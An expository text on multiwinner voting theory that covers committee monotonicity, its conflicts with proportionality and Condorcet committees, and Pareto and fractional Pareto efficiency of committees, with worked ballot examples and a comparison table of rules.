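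Approval ballots make it easier to protect a whole committee, because a voter can approve one member without moving another down. *An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) applies this idea to proportionality, the requirement that large enough groups of voters with shared preferences be suitably represented. A proportional committee should remain proportional if voters approve more of its members. The well-known definitions PJR and EJR can violate this condition, but the stronger PJR+ and EJR+ satisfy it.

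### Adding a seat

Committee monotonicity concerns how the winning committees change when the committee size k changes and the ballots stay the same. Elkind and colleagues state it in two parts. Every winning committee of size k must be part of a winning committee of size k + 1, and every winning committee of size k + 1 must contain a winning committee of size k.

The flow rule and Schulze's rule satisfy both parts because we can fill the seats one at a time. Elkind and colleagues prove that every committee-monotonic rule works similarly, by producing one or more rankings of the alternatives and taking the first k from each. Committee monotonicity lets us start with any winning committee, remove members one at a time until one is left, and add alternatives to the original committee one at a time until it contains them all. The committee at every size is a winning one, and the order in which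 alternatives enter, from the smallest committee to the largest, is the ranking.

The table compares some rules for electing a committee of k alternatives. SNTV elects the k alternatives with the most first-place votes. Bloc elects the k alternatives that appear most often among the voters' top k. STV elects alternatives that reach a quota of votes, eliminates the weakest when none does, and transfers votes to later choices.

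| Rule | Candidate monotonic | Non-crossing monotonic | Committee monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNTV | yes | yes | yes |
| Borda with k seats | yes | yes | yes |
| Bloc | yes | yes | no |
| Chamberlin–Courant | yes | no | no |
| Greedy Chamberlin–Courant | no | no | yes |
| STV | no | no | no |

Bloc can replace every winner when a seat is added. With ballots abc, acb, bca and cba, it elects a for one seat and {b, c} for two.

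Such a change would be hard to defend in a shortlist, where an applicant invited as one of three should also be invited as one of four, but it can be desirable for a representative body. In another example by Elkind and colleagues, four voters rank the candidates acbd, acdb, bcad and bcda. For one seat, c is a good compromise because everyone ranks it second. For two seats, Chamberlin–Courant elects {a, b}, which gives every voter their first choice. A committee-monotonic rule that elects c for one seat must keep c for two, so at least two voters do not get their favorite. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) notes that committee-monotonic rules are typically less proportional, though this lacks a formal proof, and suggests dropping the axiom where the setting does not require it.

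Committee monotonicity also conflicts with majority comparisons. Call a committee a weak Condorcet committee if no member loses to an outsider by majority vote, which makes it a k-maximum set of the majority relation. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* states that no committee-monotonic rule can always elect such committees when they exist. Six voters are enough to show the conflict:

- abcd, acdb, adbc
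- bcda, cdba, dbca

Suppose b beats c, c beats d and d beats b, each by 4 to 2, while a ties with all three. The only weak Condorcet committee is {a} for one seat and {b, c, d} for three, because any three-member committee containing a includes an alternative that loses to the one left out. So a rule that chooses weak Condorcet committees must elect a when there is one seat but leave it out when there are three.

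### Comparing whole committees

Even if no candidate dominates any individual member of a committee, every voter may prefer another committee. With the earlier ballots axby, bxay, aybx and byax, for example, everyone preferred {a, b} to {x, y}. *Computing and Testing Pareto Optimal Committees* (Aziz, Lang and Monnot, 2018) uses the same profile with different candidate names.

The responsive extension extends a voter's preferences over candidates to committees. A voter finds committee V at least as good as committee W if we can pair each member of W with a different member of V that the voter likes at least as much. A committee is Pareto efficient if no other committee of the same size is at least as good for every voter and better for some voter.

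Borda passes this test on complete rankings. If every voter can match the members of W with members of V in this way, V has at least as many Borda points in total, and strictly more if any voter prefers V, so W cannot consist of the k highest scorers. Aziz and colleagues point out that the same argument works for any scoring rule that gives strictly more points for higher positions. The flow rule also passes on complete rankings, because it then selects the same committees as Borda.

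Other network rules that are efficient for one seat can fail for two. Suppose three more alternatives, p, q and r, join the four-voter profile:

- axbypqr
- pqrbxay
- qraybxp
- rbyaxpq

Everyone still prefers {a, b} to {x, y}. But p beats q, q beats r, r beats each of a, b, x and y, and each of these four beats p, all by 3 votes to 1. No capacity is higher than 3, and paths of strength 3 connect every alternative to every other. Schulze's rule therefore ties all seven alternatives. Maximin and the arborescence rule also tie them, so all three rules can elect {x, y} for k = 2. The committee {a, b} is also among the tied winners, but a random or fixed tie-break may not choose it.

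Aziz and colleagues prove that checking whether a given committee is efficient under the responsive extension is coNP-complete, even with strict rankings, so no polynomial-time test exists unless P = NP. Finding an efficient committee is easy, however, because choosing the candidates with the highest Borda scores is enough.

The result also depends on what voters want from a committee. With ballots abcd and dcba, both voters prefer {a, d} to {b, c} if they care only about their favorite member. If they care only about their least favorite member, both prefer {b, c}.

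### Recent work on efficient committees

Two papers from 2026 study this question mainly for approval ballots, where a committee is Pareto efficient if no other committee of the same size gives every voter at least as many approved members and some voter more. In *Pareto Optimality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, Schünke (2026) identifies two cases in which checking single candidates is enough. In the first, the candidates can be placed in a line, for example from left to right politically, so that each voter approves a consecutive group. In the second, the voters can be placed in a line so that each candidate's supporters are consecutive. In both cases, a committee is efficient if and only if it satisfies inclusion, meaning that no outsider dominates a member.

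Schünke also proves that in these cases any efficient committee can gain a member and remain efficient. The same holds in general when the committee has one member, or when at most three candidates are outside it. Schünke expected it to hold for all committees, but a month later *Fractional Pareto-Optimality in Multiwinner Voting* (Becker, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) showed that it does not. Someone who fills seats one at a time can therefore reach an efficient committee that becomes inefficient whichever candidate is added next.

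Becker and colleagues propose a stricter condition that avoids this problem. Suppose each voter gives every candidate a value and judges a committee by the sum of its members' values. A fractional committee gives each candidate a share of a seat between 0 and 1, with the shares adding up to k. A committee is fractionally Pareto efficient if no fractional committee is at least as good for every voter and better for some voter.

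A classical optimization theorem implies that a committee satisfies this condition exactly when we can give each voter a positive weight so that the committee has the highest weighted total value. The committee then consists of the k candidates with the highest weighted scores, so adding the candidate with the next-highest score gives a committee of size k + 1 that also satisfies the condition. A polynomial-time algorithm can check whether such weights exist.

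The cost is that the condition can reject compromises. Suppose there is one seat and two voters, who value three candidates as follows:

| | First candidate | Second candidate | Third candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1** | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **Voter 2** | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Electing the first candidate is Pareto efficient, but half a seat for each of the other two would give both voters 1.5. Becker and colleagues find a similar conflict with rules that favor equality. Proportional approval voting, under which each additional approved member adds less to a voter's satisfaction, can elect committees that violate the fractional condition.

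They defend the condition by replacing each candidate with the same number of identical copies and multiplying the number of seats by that number. A committee is fractionally efficient exactly when its copied version is Pareto efficient for every number of copies. With two copies of each candidate and two seats, electing both copies of the first candidate gives each voter a value of 2, while electing one copy of each of the others gives each voter 3. This argument is persuasive for funding divisible projects, one of their examples. It is weaker for a single office, because electing either of the other candidates would give one of the two voters a candidate they value at 0.
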